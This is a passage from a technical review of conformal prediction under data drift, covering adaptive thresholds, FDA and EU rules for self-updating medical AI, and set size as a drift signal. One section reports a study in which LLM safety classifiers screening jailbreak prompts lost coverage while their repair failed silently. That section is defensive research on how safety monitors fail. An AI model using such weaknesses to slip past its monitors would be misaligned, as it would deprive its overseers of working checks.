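A reset also discards data that may become useful again. If hospital stays are harder to predict every winter, a hospital that resets in December and again in March has to recalibrate from scratch for both seasons each year. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, propose keeping a separate set of scores and a separate adapted level for each recurring regime, such as day and night in electricity demand.

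This method needs a model that estimates the probability of each regime. It combines the intervals of the most likely regimes, adding regimes until their probabilities total at least 90%. After each outcome, it draws one regime according to these probabilities and applies ACI's update to that regime's level. If the model predicts the switch from night to day, the method can use the daytime threshold before the first miss. Even with poor regime predictions, long-run coverage returns to its target, as long as the regimes and the predictions occur in stable proportions over time.

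Sun and Yu tested the method on six datasets, including road traffic and the movements of dancing honeybees, with only 60 to 300 predictions per series. Average coverage was between 90.2% and 95.0%, compared with 86.3% to 90.0% for ACI, and the intervals were narrower on five of the six datasets. They count any average below 90% as a failure, so ACI failed on electricity demand with 89.8%, although its intervals were on average a third as wide as those of Sun and Yu's method. In simulations, giving the method wrong regime labels half the time barely affected coverage and widened the intervals by 4% to 11%.

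Sun and Yu acknowledge that the method adapts slowly if regimes change often or unpredictably. It also has no set of errors for a regime that is new to the model. After a reorganisation of the wards, it would add the new errors to the sets for existing regimes and record only switches between those regimes.

### A repair that failed silently

Recalibrating afresh requires new outcomes, and some systems receive hardly any. For example, a safety classifier screens prompts sent to a language model and estimates the probability that each is harmful, but nobody checks most of its decisions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether such a system could detect a change and then adjust its prediction sets without new labels.

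Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful ones such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The detector compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 probabilities with a frozen reference. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. Leong counted 86.8% of the runs as successes. In the rest, the alarm came before the change or also went off on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-probability window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The detector did well, but the task was easy because the streams switched from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. These results don't show that it would notice a loss of accuracy.

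After an alarm, the system was meant to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resembled the new prompts. As in WATCH, the weights came from a simple model trained to tell old cases from new ones, here using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. These representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred prompts. For three of the four classifiers, the simple model separated old from new perfectly. It therefore scored every calibration case as entirely unlike the new prompts and gave each the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as not reweighting.

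Nothing in the system's output revealed the failure. The effective sample size, a common check on such weights, was 300 out of 300, normally a reassuring result. On paraphrased prompts, the sets for Llama Guard, one of the affected classifiers, contained the right label 17.5% of the time before the repair and 19% after it, against a target of 90%. The repair partly worked for the fourth classifier, raising coverage on the same kind of prompt from 39.5% to 78.5%.

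Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights prevented the collapse. On jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for another classifier, ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong measured this gain only on jailbreaks. Even correct weights could not have fully corrected for the change, because all the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful.

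False alarms were also a problem on realistic traffic. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included programming questions and creative writing. Setting the alarm limit on the same kind of mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. With automatic resets, each of those false alarms would have made the system discard a good calibration set.

### Choosing what to do after an alarm

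Recalibration is sometimes the wrong response to drift. If a software update has broken the model's inputs, the hospital should go back to the previous version. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model, requesting labels, retraining, rolling back and handing cases to a person. Each action has a cost, from 0.2 units for recalibration to 12 for retraining.

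The system uses changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and its calibration to estimate what kind of drift is under way. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to compute an upper limit on the current error rate. While this limit is below 20%, the system may choose only the actions that need fewer resources. Above 20%, it hands cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining.

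In one test, Lamaakal and colleagues used microscope images of lymph nodes from a series of hospitals. With alarms alone, there were 46 safety violations and recovery took 210 time steps. Adapting the model continuously reduced the violations to three, at a total cost of 58 units. Their system had no violations, recovered in 62 steps and had a total cost of 24.6 units. Without the upper limit on the error rate, it had seven violations and took 98 steps to recover, so checking against real labels made much of the difference.

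The check needs a fair number of labels. If the model gets 10 of 100 sampled cases wrong, even a simple 95% upper limit on its error rate for a single check is about 22%, and a limit that holds over repeated checks is higher. The system would then hand cases to a person even though the model may be working as well as ever.

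## The case for changing a deployed model only under an approved plan

The four views so far let the operator decide how to respond to drift. In medicine, the law restricts that choice. Regulators authorise a product on evidence of how it behaves, and a correction to its output changes that behaviour. On this view, the manufacturer should specify such corrections before the product goes into use, limit how much they can change the output, record each one and report failures.

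These rules probably don't cover the bed manager's forecasts. US law excludes software for hospital administration from the definition of a medical device, and in Europe software counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose. A better test is an imaginary tool that predicts each patient's blood potassium for the next day. Very high potassium can stop the heart, so doctors put a patient on a heart monitor if the tool's 90% interval reaches 6.0 millimoles per litre. If the tool predicts 5.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the interval runs from 4.6 to 5.8, and the patient stays off the monitor. If ACI raises the threshold to 0.9, the interval runs from 4.3 to 6.1, and the patient goes on the monitor even though the model and its prediction haven't changed.

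The hospital collects 20 potassium results a day, and the tool updates its adapted level every night with γ = 0.005. After a day with five misses instead of the expected two, the level falls by 0.005 × 3 = 0.015.

### What the FDA expects in a plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally may not ship the device across state lines, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

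The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

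In the first part, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and states for each whether software or people will make it, whether it will apply to every device or differ between sites, and how often it will happen. The FDA gives a range of frequencies from once a year or less to continuously. The second part, the protocol, covers data handling, retraining, testing and the update itself, with acceptance criteria the manufacturer sets beforehand. If a change fails its test and the cause lies within the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the device as it was. In the third part, the manufacturer considers the changes individually and together, since two harmless changes may do harm in combination.

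The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on them and discuss them with the agency before applying. None of the six imaginary devices in the guidance updates its own software. The closest to the potassium tool is a program that recommends ventilator settings, which its manufacturer retrains for individual sites. In one version, the plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the measure of what counts as the right answer) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. The potassium tool could face the same problem if the hospital's laboratory changed its method of measuring potassium, because ACI would then count misses against a different standard.

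### The European rules and their dates

Two European laws would apply to the potassium tool. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, is already in force. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, a medical device that consists of AI software is high-risk if an outside organisation, called a notified body, must check that it meets the legal requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment. The potassium tool would need a notified body's assessment because doctors use it to decide on care and a wrong decision could be fatal.

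Article 43(4) of the AI Act is the closest European equivalent of the American plan. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". The article exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The potassium tool could easily develop one. Suppose its wider intervals lead doctors to put more patients on monitors and treat them sooner. Some patients' potassium then drops below the interval, which counts as a miss. The misses lower the adapted level and widen the intervals further, so still more patients get early treatment. ACI can't distinguish misses caused by this early treatment from those caused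 by model error.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as those used in hiring or education, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

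The rules may change again before 2028. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects manufacturers to go through a single assessment that covers both laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal that would go further, applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements to medical devices only where the Commission explicitly extended them.

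### Whether each nightly update is a change

If the FDA had authorised the potassium tool with ACI built in from the start, the manufacturer could argue that a moving threshold is part of normal operation. Some pacemakers similarly speed up when the wearer climbs stairs, and this doesn't make them new devices. However, the FDA's guidance includes devices that adapt continuously to new data during use, and it treats those adaptations as modifications for a plan to cover. The guidance mostly concerns changes to the AI model, whereas ACI changes only the threshold. Because the guidance doesn't mention conformal prediction, it is unclear whether ACI's threshold changes would need a plan.

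The answer is clearer if the FDA authorised the tool with a fixed threshold and the manufacturer wants to add ACI later. Adding ACI would change the device's design and could affect safety, as the example of the patient with a predicted potassium of 5.2 shows. The manufacturer would probably need a new submission, unless a plan already covered the addition.

Treating every nightly result as a separate version would be unworkable. The tool would have its own level at each site, so 50 hospitals would produce 18,250 versions a year. US rules require a new identifier for each new version of many devices, and the FDA expects labelling to reflect the version in use, including any site-specific changes. The agency is unlikely to want 18,250 identifiers for one potassium tool, but the guidance does not define what counts as a new version.

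Under the EU's AI Act, a manufacturer that documented ACI's update rule from the start would have a good case that the updates are not a substantial modification. The Act's definition of that term covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. Whether ACI "continues to learn" may therefore matter less than it seems to. The Act does not define the phrase, but ACI fits its ordinary meaning because it adjusts a single number in response to outcomes.

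The Medical Device Regulation contains no such exemption for planned changes. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. A notified body might accept the update rule as part of the original design, but the Regulation doesn't make clear whether this is allowed.

The question matters even for tools already in use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period in Article 111(2) of the AI Act. Under this provision, high-risk systems on the market before the new rules apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. If a nightly update counted as such a change, the potassium tool would lose its exemption on the first night.

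### Approving the rule or its results

Approving the update rule rather than each threshold it produces makes statistical sense because the thresholds change too quickly to test individually. Estimating a threshold's coverage to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 outcomes. The potassium tool takes 20 days to collect that many, and by then it has replaced the threshold 19 times. The manufacturer can test the rule beforehand, for example by replaying old patient records with and without artificial drift, and the FDA's protocol can include such a test.

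A regulator who approves a rule also needs to know how far it can go. One possible guardrail is a floor of 0.02 on the adapted level. On stable data, ordinary noise would almost never bring the level that low, because the floor is more than five standard deviations below the target of 0.1. However, like the cap on the robot's radius, the floor weakens ACI's long-run guarantee. For a model with normally distributed errors and a large, fixed calibration set, the long-run miss rates would be:

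| Size of errors after the change | Fixed threshold | ACI with a floor of 0.02 | ACI without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter larger | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Half as large again | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| Twice as large | 41% | 24% | 10% |
| Three times as large | 58% | 44% | 10% |

With the floor, ACI fully corrects a small drift and partly corrects a large one. Anyone monitoring coverage can see the remaining misses. If the errors doubled, the level would typically reach the floor on the fourth night, and the manufacturer could arrange for an engineer to be called automatically when that happens.

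The FDA also recommends comparing each modified device with both its last version and the original. For ACI, comparison with the last version is almost useless. On stable data, chance typically moves the level by only 0.007 a night, so today's tool nearly always looks like yesterday's. If the model's errors grew by half, nightly comparisons might never raise concern, but comparison with the original would show that the threshold had risen by 50% since authorisation. The original device therefore serves the same purpose as the frozen reference in the third view, and here the regulator recommends using it.

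The acceptance criteria are just as important. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will make sure that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. For a prediction interval, the corresponding measures are coverage and width. If the plan for the potassium tool tested only coverage, the tool could pass with intervals so wide that every patient went on a monitor. The manufacturer should therefore set a maximum width in advance, based on how doctors use the interval, although the guidance does not require one.

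### What to record and what to show doctors

Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer documents each modification in its quality system, the procedures and records required of medical device makers. The guidance cites a rule that manufacturers must keep such records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that providers can identify new risks and substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months.

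Six months would be too short to detect slow drift such as EuroSCORE's, which developed over ten years. A provider could dispute what period is appropriate, so a careful hospital would ask for the full history in its contract.

Neither the guidance nor the Act specifies what a self-adjusting threshold should record. A useful log would contain each prediction, outcome and score, together with the level, the threshold and the version of the calibration set in use at the time. An auditor could then check the level against the number of misses. For example, 112 misses in 1,000 outcomes, 12 more than expected, should have lowered the level from 0.1 to 0.04. If the level is 0.07 and has never reached its floor, something other than the approved rule has changed it. Perhaps an engineer reset it, or some outcomes never reached the system.

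Missing outcomes can skew ACI even when the arithmetic is right. Doctors are more likely to repeat a potassium test for patients who worry them, so the results that reach ACI come disproportionately from difficult cases. The level may then fall because of who gets tested. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they will handle missing data, and for this tool the method they choose could change every interval.

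The same records can inform doctors. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about changes in performance, and it asks how version information will appear beside the device's output. The potassium tool could display its current threshold of 0.9 next to the original 0.6, so that doctors would see that its forecasts have become less precise.

### Whether anyone has to report a falling level

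US manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they recurred. The reporting rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including claims in the labelling, or otherwise to perform as intended. If the label specifies 90% coverage and ACI delivers it, the tool meets that specification however far its level has fallen. A regulator could still argue that a tool with uselessly wide intervals no longer performs as intended. The failure would be much easier to establish if the label also specified a maximum width.

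The European definition is broader. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an incident includes any deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance, and intervals 50% wider than before would seem to qualify. But manufacturers have to report an individual incident only if it is serious, meaning that it led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. They also have to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents as a trend if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.

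ACI could easily hide such a trend if the manufacturer counts misses. In 90 days the tool makes 1,800 predictions and should miss 180 times. If its errors grew by half at the start of that period, ACI would allow about 17 extra misses before the level settled. An ordinary test would not distinguish 197 misses from 180, but a record of average interval width would show the change clearly. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer defines the expected frequency of incidents in its documentation, so what it chooses to count may decide whether it has to file a report.

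European manufacturers also have to report field safety corrective actions, which they take to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. If an engineer noticed that the potassium intervals were missing too many dangerous values and raised the threshold at every hospital, the manufacturer would probably have to report the change. ACI can make the same correction over a few nights without anyone deciding to, and the Regulation does not address whether a planned, automatic adjustment counts as a field safety corrective action.

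The AI Act adds little here. For medical devices, Article 73 limits the reporting duty to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients, because the Medical Device Regulation already covers harm to health. Article 72 would require the provider to analyse a falling level as part of its monitoring, but not to report it to an authority. If the analysis revealed a risk to health, other provisions of the Act would require the provider to investigate and inform the authorities.

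In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that it needs better answers about monitoring AI devices. It noted that many undergo mainly retrospective or static tests, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked manufacturers and hospitals what triggers a closer evaluation and how they define and respond to worsening performance. The agency stressed that the request was not guidance and proposed no policy change.

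A plan could fill the gap for a single device. US law allows the FDA to require that a plan include notification if the device does not function as intended. For the potassium tool, the FDA and the manufacturer could agree that a level below 0.055 counts as such a case. If misses on stable data are independent, that threshold would produce a false alarm about once every 20,000 outcomes, or once every three years or slightly less at one hospital. Across 50 hospitals, the manufacturer could expect a false alarm about every three weeks and would need a way to investigate alarms before notifying anyone.

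### The cost of waiting for approval

The strongest argument against this view is that patients keep using the tool while a repair awaits approval. The FDA aims to decide most applications for devices similar to one already on the market within 90 days of review, and preparing an application takes more time. If the potassium tool's errors grew by half and its threshold stayed fixed, it would miss about 490 of the 1,800 values in those 90 days, or 310 more than promised. ACI would limit the excess to about 17.

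A regulator could reply that the hospital doesn't have to keep using a failing tool. Doctors can repeat the blood test or put more patients on monitors, and the manufacturer can warn them or withdraw the product. That works if someone has noticed the failure and the hospital has enough staff and monitors. Withdrawing a tool that doctors depend on may also do harm.

The FDA's rule for failed tests has a related weakness. When a proposed change fails, the manufacturer leaves the device as it was, which is sensible if the existing version is safe, but under drift that version may be failing. A nightly update that narrowly misses its target could still be much better for patients than yesterday's threshold, so a plan for ACI should specify a fallback, such as a wider fixed interval or an on-screen warning.

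However, most of the delay disappears if the approved plan authorises the automatic correction. The regulator then reviews ACI once, and the tool can adjust every night without a new submission. ACI suits such a plan better than retraining does because its rule fits on one line, changes one number and has limits anyone can check. A retrained model may differ from the old one in ways nobody predicted.

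The manufacturer would still have to choose those limits well at the start, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a step size of 0.005 proved too slow, the manufacturer could not simply raise it to 0.02. It could reduce this problem by specifying DtACI, which chooses among step sizes that the plan could list in advance. The regulator would then have to review a more complicated rule with a weaker long-run guarantee.

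No plan can cover every kind of drift. Once the level reaches its floor, an engineer has to find the cause, and the hospital must wait for approval again before making any repair outside the plan.

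## Whether the cost of restored coverage shows in larger prediction sets

People who favour continuous correction argue that it does not hide drift. When a model gets worse, they say, ACI can restore coverage only by enlarging the prediction sets, and users can see that. If the potassium tool's threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9, doctors get an interval 1.8 millimoles per litre wide instead of 1.2, whatever the coverage rate.

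For many numerical forecasts, restoring coverage makes the prediction sets larger. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, however, Dubey and Huo ran an online correction and a fixed threshold on the same language-model scores, and one shift nearly quadrupled the misses at the fixed threshold while leaving the size of the corrected sets almost unchanged.

### Why good coverage proves so little

A method can reach 90% coverage without using any data by randomly issuing all-inclusive sets 90% of the time and empty sets otherwise. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a version without randomness, which uses the largest possible set at 90% of the time steps and the smallest at the rest, on a fixed schedule. Its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the same rate as in ACI's long-run guarantee.

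*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* uses sets of this kind to prove that long-run coverage can be exactly right while regret, the sum of the individual sets' coverage errors, grows by at least α per outcome. Low average regret does ensure that long-run coverage is close to its target, because the long-run coverage error is never larger than the average regret per outcome.

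A second kind of regret penalises sets of the wrong size and, as in DtACI, weights sets that are too small nine times as heavily as sets that are too large. The method's regret is its total penalty minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. The fixed schedule does badly on this measure even with simple data. However, Susmann and colleagues show that the measure can't replace coverage. If the prediction is always 0 and the outcome is always 1, an interval from −0.99 to 0.99 misses every time, yet its penalty is close to the lowest possible.

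Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test of coverage in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. Their method must reach the target coverage separately among the sets that share a threshold and within any groups of cases the operator names. Sets that are always either full or empty fail this test because the full ones cover 100% of outcomes and the empty ones cover none.

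These stricter measures rule out useless methods but don't reveal a useless model. Suppose all of a model's errors double and the operator's method doubles the threshold to match. The only change in the sets is that they are larger. Each still has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, so coverage is right at every threshold. Regret is also low, because it compares the method with the best threshold for the same bad model.

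### When sets have to grow

With the absolute error as the score, errors that grow by half require intervals 50% wider, and no online method can avoid this.

Susmann and colleagues simulated a larger change, with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.2 for 250 observations and 0.7 for the next 250. A correct 90% interval therefore has to more than triple in width, from 0.66 to 2.30, and anyone who recorded the width of a fully corrected interval would have seen this increase. Of the four successors to ACI they tested, only AgACI and DtACI kept coverage close to the target.

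Extra width can also be a sign of bias, but an engineer still has to investigate to find the cause. The same researchers added intervals to weekly forecasts of the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. In the 2011–12 season, one model's forecasts were too low for much of the season. The online methods widened the intervals symmetrically, which pushed the lower ends down to unrealistic values. With normal errors, a bias of one standard deviation makes a symmetric 90% interval 39% wider, and removing the bias would restore the original width.

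Prediction sets don't necessarily grow when a model gets worse, if the mix of cases changes at the same time. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are easy to predict, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one day, and the rest are hard, with a standard deviation of three days. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 3.84 days. Later, the share of easy patients rises to 80%, and all errors grow by a quarter. The threshold falls to 2.97 days, so the intervals are 23% narrower even though the model has become worse for both kinds of patient.

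Scores that divide the error by the model's estimate of the noise cause a different problem. If a fault halves those estimates, every score doubles. At the old threshold, 41% of outcomes would then be misses if the errors are normal. ACI doubles the threshold, and because the width of an interval is the threshold multiplied by the noise estimate, the width returns to its original value. The forecasts are as precise for users as before, but an engineer would want to know about the fault.

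### What online methods add to the width

ACI makes intervals slightly wider even when nothing drifts. The level wanders around its target, and a fall widens the interval by more than an equal rise narrows it. With standard normal errors, a level of 0.085 gives a threshold of 1.722 and a level of 0.115 gives 1.576. The first is 0.077 above the correct value of 1.645, and the second is only 0.069 below it. Zaffran and colleagues prove that for small step sizes the average extra width is about

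Q″(1 − α) × γα(1 − α)/2,

where Q(p) is the score that a share p of cases stay below and Q″ measures how sharply that curve bends. For normal errors and a 90% target, this comes to about 0.3% at γ = 0.005 and 1.6% at γ = 0.03. The formula assumes that scores have an upper limit, because a single infinite interval would make the average width infinite.

Infinite intervals are the larger drawback. Zaffran and colleagues counted them in simulations with 50,000 predictions per setting, using noise that was correlated over time but never drifted. With γ = 0.01, at most 0.06% of intervals were infinite. With γ = 0.05, the share ranged from 1% to 6.2% and was highest where the noise was most strongly correlated.

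They also checked whether those outcomes were hard to cover. In one setting with weak correlation, γ = 0.05 produced 562 infinite intervals, and the finite intervals from γ = 0.01 missed only 53 (9.4%) of the same outcomes. A 90% interval misses about that often anyway, so the infinite intervals were not concentrated on the hard cases. Even in the setting where infinite intervals were most often justified, the finite ones missed only 23% of the same outcomes.

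The choice of summary also affects whether larger prediction sets are visible. Zaffran and colleagues reported the median width, and also the average width after capping each interval based on the largest error in the test data. When the noise was fairly strongly correlated, larger step sizes reduced the median but raised the average, because typical intervals became narrower while more intervals became infinite. An operator who reported only the median would see an improvement and miss the increase in infinite intervals.

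The amount of widening also depends on how the operator tunes the method. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) presents a method that plans several forecasts ahead to keep intervals short. In its comparisons, a moderate share of ACI's intervals were infinite when ACI was tuned for tight control of coverage, and none were infinite under loose control. With the new method, fewer than 1% of intervals were infinite when it planned three steps ahead, but the share reached 5–6% on two datasets when it planned seven to nine steps ahead. A rise in infinite sets after someone changes such a setting is therefore weak evidence about the model.

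On real data, correction can even make sets smaller. Zaffran and colleagues predicted hourly French electricity prices for 2019. Intervals with a fixed level covered more than 90% of prices, probably because 2019 had few of the price spikes seen in earlier years. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 narrowed the intervals and had the smallest median width of any method with correct coverage. The narrower intervals reflected a calmer market rather than an improved model.

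The more interval widths jump around, the more intervals an operator has to average before a trend is clear. Susmann and colleagues measure this variation with the path length, which adds up all the changes in width from one interval to the next. In one run of their simulation with the noise jump, the steadiest method had a path length of 13.2 and the most erratic had 51.1, but their coverage was almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.2%.

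### When a set stops helping

A prediction set helps with a decision only if it rules out an outcome that would call for a different action. The potassium tool puts patients on a heart monitor if their interval reaches 6.0, so its usefulness depends on how many patients that rule selects. Suppose its predictions are normally distributed with a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Size of errors | Threshold for 90% coverage | Patients selected for a monitor |
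|---|---|---|
| As at authorisation | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Half as large again | 0.9 | 5.5% |
| Twice as large | 1.2 | 16% |
| Three times as large | 1.8 | 58% |

When the intervals become 50% wider, the number of patients selected for monitoring roughly quadruples. A ward with monitors for one patient in ten runs out of them at a threshold of about 1.06, when errors have grown by three-quarters. Doctors then have to choose among the selected patients some other way, even though coverage is still 90% and the intervals are still finite. The number of patients selected is probably the most useful measure of set size for this ward, because staff already know how many they can handle.

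*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) builds a size limit into the method itself, so that the user reports an interval only if it is shorter than a chosen length. Such a limit restricts what the operator can promise. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, an interval that reaches λ either side of the prediction has a miss rate of

2(1 − Φ(λ/σ)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A limit of 0.6 allows the potassium tool a 10% miss rate at first. After its errors have grown by half, the same limit means a miss rate of 27%, and no interval can be both short enough and as reliable as promised.

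Some patients are easier to predict than others, and they may still get an interval when the others no longer do. The share of patients who get one would then fall as the model got worse. Staff might notice the loss of precision more easily from that share than from the average width, because each missing interval is a case where the tool offers no help.

### The same scores under both methods

Dubey and Huo's comparison tests the defenders' claim most directly. They had the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct score the ten options of each question in an exam benchmark. An option's score was higher when the model assigned its wording a lower probability, averaged over eight versions of the prompt with reference passages from different subjects. They set the fixed threshold using 80 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10%. The online method started from the same scores but kept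 adjusting its threshold to hold the miss rate at 10%.

As in their main test of the alarm, the researchers switched to a single subject after 500 questions. They repeated this with five different divisions of the questions. The averages after the change were:

| Questions after the change | Online miss rate | Options per online set | Fixed-threshold miss rate | Options per fixed-threshold set | Drift alarm |
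|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 10.1% | 8.84 | 12.6% | 8.63 | Silent |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 8.54 | 23.6% | 7.71 | Raised |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 8.89 | 48.6% | 5.65 | Raised |

The alarm, a wealth process on misses at the fixed threshold, went off within 1,000 questions of the change in all 30 philosophy runs and within 2,500 in all 30 computer science runs. A switch to business questions was harmless. The miss rate was 9.7% with the online method and 6.7% with the fixed threshold, and the alarm did not go off.

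An operator who saw only the online output would have had little reason to suspect the philosophy shift. The miss rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the average set grew by 0.05 options. The online output was even more misleading for computer science, where the sets became smaller although the fixed threshold's miss rate almost doubled. The operator might have taken the smaller sets as a sign that the questions were easier.

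Dubey and Huo found a similar pattern with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, on three collections of text. The alarm went off in every run on the first collection, in 27% of runs on the second and in none on the third. The online method's miss rates were 12.1%, 11.8% and 10.8%, respectively. The first two rates are nearly identical, although the alarm went off far more often on the first collection.

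### Why the online sets hardly grew

Before the shift, the online method's sets for Qwen already averaged 8.84 of the ten options, so they had almost no room to grow. Random sets cover the right answer in proportion to their average size, so they would need 8.99 options to match the method's 89.9% coverage. Using the model's scores therefore made the sets only 0.15 options smaller than random sets with the same coverage.

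After the switch to philosophy, the model's sets had 8.89 options, and random sets would have needed 8.93 to match the online coverage, so the saving had shrunk to 0.04. The model may have lost most of its small contribution, but that loss would change set size by only about a tenth of an option. With so few different questions, chance could easily explain a difference that small.

The experiment shows that set size can fail as a sign of drift when a model is weak to begin with, but not that it would fail for a good model. Dubey and Huo describe the sets as inefficient and offer the results as evidence about monitoring, not about answering exam questions. A stronger model might start with sets of two options, and if a shift made its scores worthless, 90% coverage would require about nine, which would be an obvious increase.

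The fixed threshold's sets shrank for a different reason. On philosophy questions, more options scored above the threshold and were excluded, including many right answers. The average set fell from 8.63 options to 5.65, and misses rose sharply. Random sets of 5.65 options would have covered 56.5% of right answers, while the model's sets covered 51.4%. The experiment used 127 different philosophy questions, too few to show that the model was worse than random. But an operator who took small sets as a sign of confidence would have been misled.

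The online method raised its threshold until the prediction sets again included the options they had excluded. This offset the rise in the scores, the clearest evidence of the shift. The size of the corrected sets depends instead on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

In computer science, the average online set contained 7.94 wrong options before the change and 7.64 afterwards. By this measure, the model was no worse at ruling out wrong answers and needed only a higher threshold. A defender of continuous correction could fairly say that the method made the right repair and that the smaller sets accurately reflected it. However, an operator would also want to know that the old threshold had stopped working, and neither coverage nor set size showed this.

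### Reading coverage, size and frozen misses together

The size of prediction sets works best as a sign of drift for numerical outcomes, where errors have a natural unit and intervals have room to widen. With normal errors, a large calibration set and γ = 0.005, the width typically varies by only 4% to 5% by chance, so growth of 25% is easy to distinguish from chance. The width should be compared with the original system's, as with the potassium tool's threshold. For sets of labels, size is informative only if the sets start out much smaller than randomly chosen sets would need to be for the same coverage. Infinite or all-inclusive sets need to be counted separately.

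Counting misses at a frozen threshold fills some of the gaps left by tracking set size, but set size can also reveal problems that those misses don't. Suppose a diagnostic model's sets include every disease to which it gives a probability of at least 5%. At first it usually gives the right disease 90% and every other disease less than 5%. Later it starts to confuse three diseases and gives each about a third. The right one is still in the set, so misses don't increase and an alarm based on them doesn't go off. But the sets have grown from one disease to three, and the doctor has lost most of the help the model used to give.

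If the corrected sets are on target, the other two measures suggest where to look:

| Size of the corrected sets | Misses at the frozen threshold | What to investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | More | Whether the model has become less precise or biased |
| Unchanged or smaller | More | Whether the scores have shifted, or the sets had no room to grow |
| Larger | Unchanged | Whether the model confuses more answers, or someone has retuned the online method |
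| Smaller | Fewer | Whether cases have become easier or the model has improved |

If coverage is also below target, the correction may still be catching up, or it may have reached a limit, such as the minimum for the potassium tool's level.

Reporting all three adds little work. Dubey and Huo note that both methods use the same scores, so they can run side by side without retrieving more documents. An operator can also see the size of the frozen sets before any outcomes arrive. In the philosophy runs, it fell by about a third. A change that large in either direction is worth checking, although it may be harmless.

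Averages over all cases can still mislead. In the example of easy and hard patients, the intervals became narrower, coverage stayed at 90%, and a frozen threshold would have missed only about 6% of the new patients. All three figures would have looked like an improvement, although the model had become worse for both groups. The hospital would have discovered this only by reporting errors separately for each group.

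## Which kinds of drift can pass unseen

A frozen threshold keeps producing extra misses for as long as a model's errors stay large. An adaptive threshold produces them only until it catches up with the larger errors, so a hospital that watches only its live miss rate gets a limited amount of evidence of the drift. Atarmla calculates that amount for the threshold form.

### A fixed budget of misses

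Adding up the threshold's updates over T outcomes gives

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).

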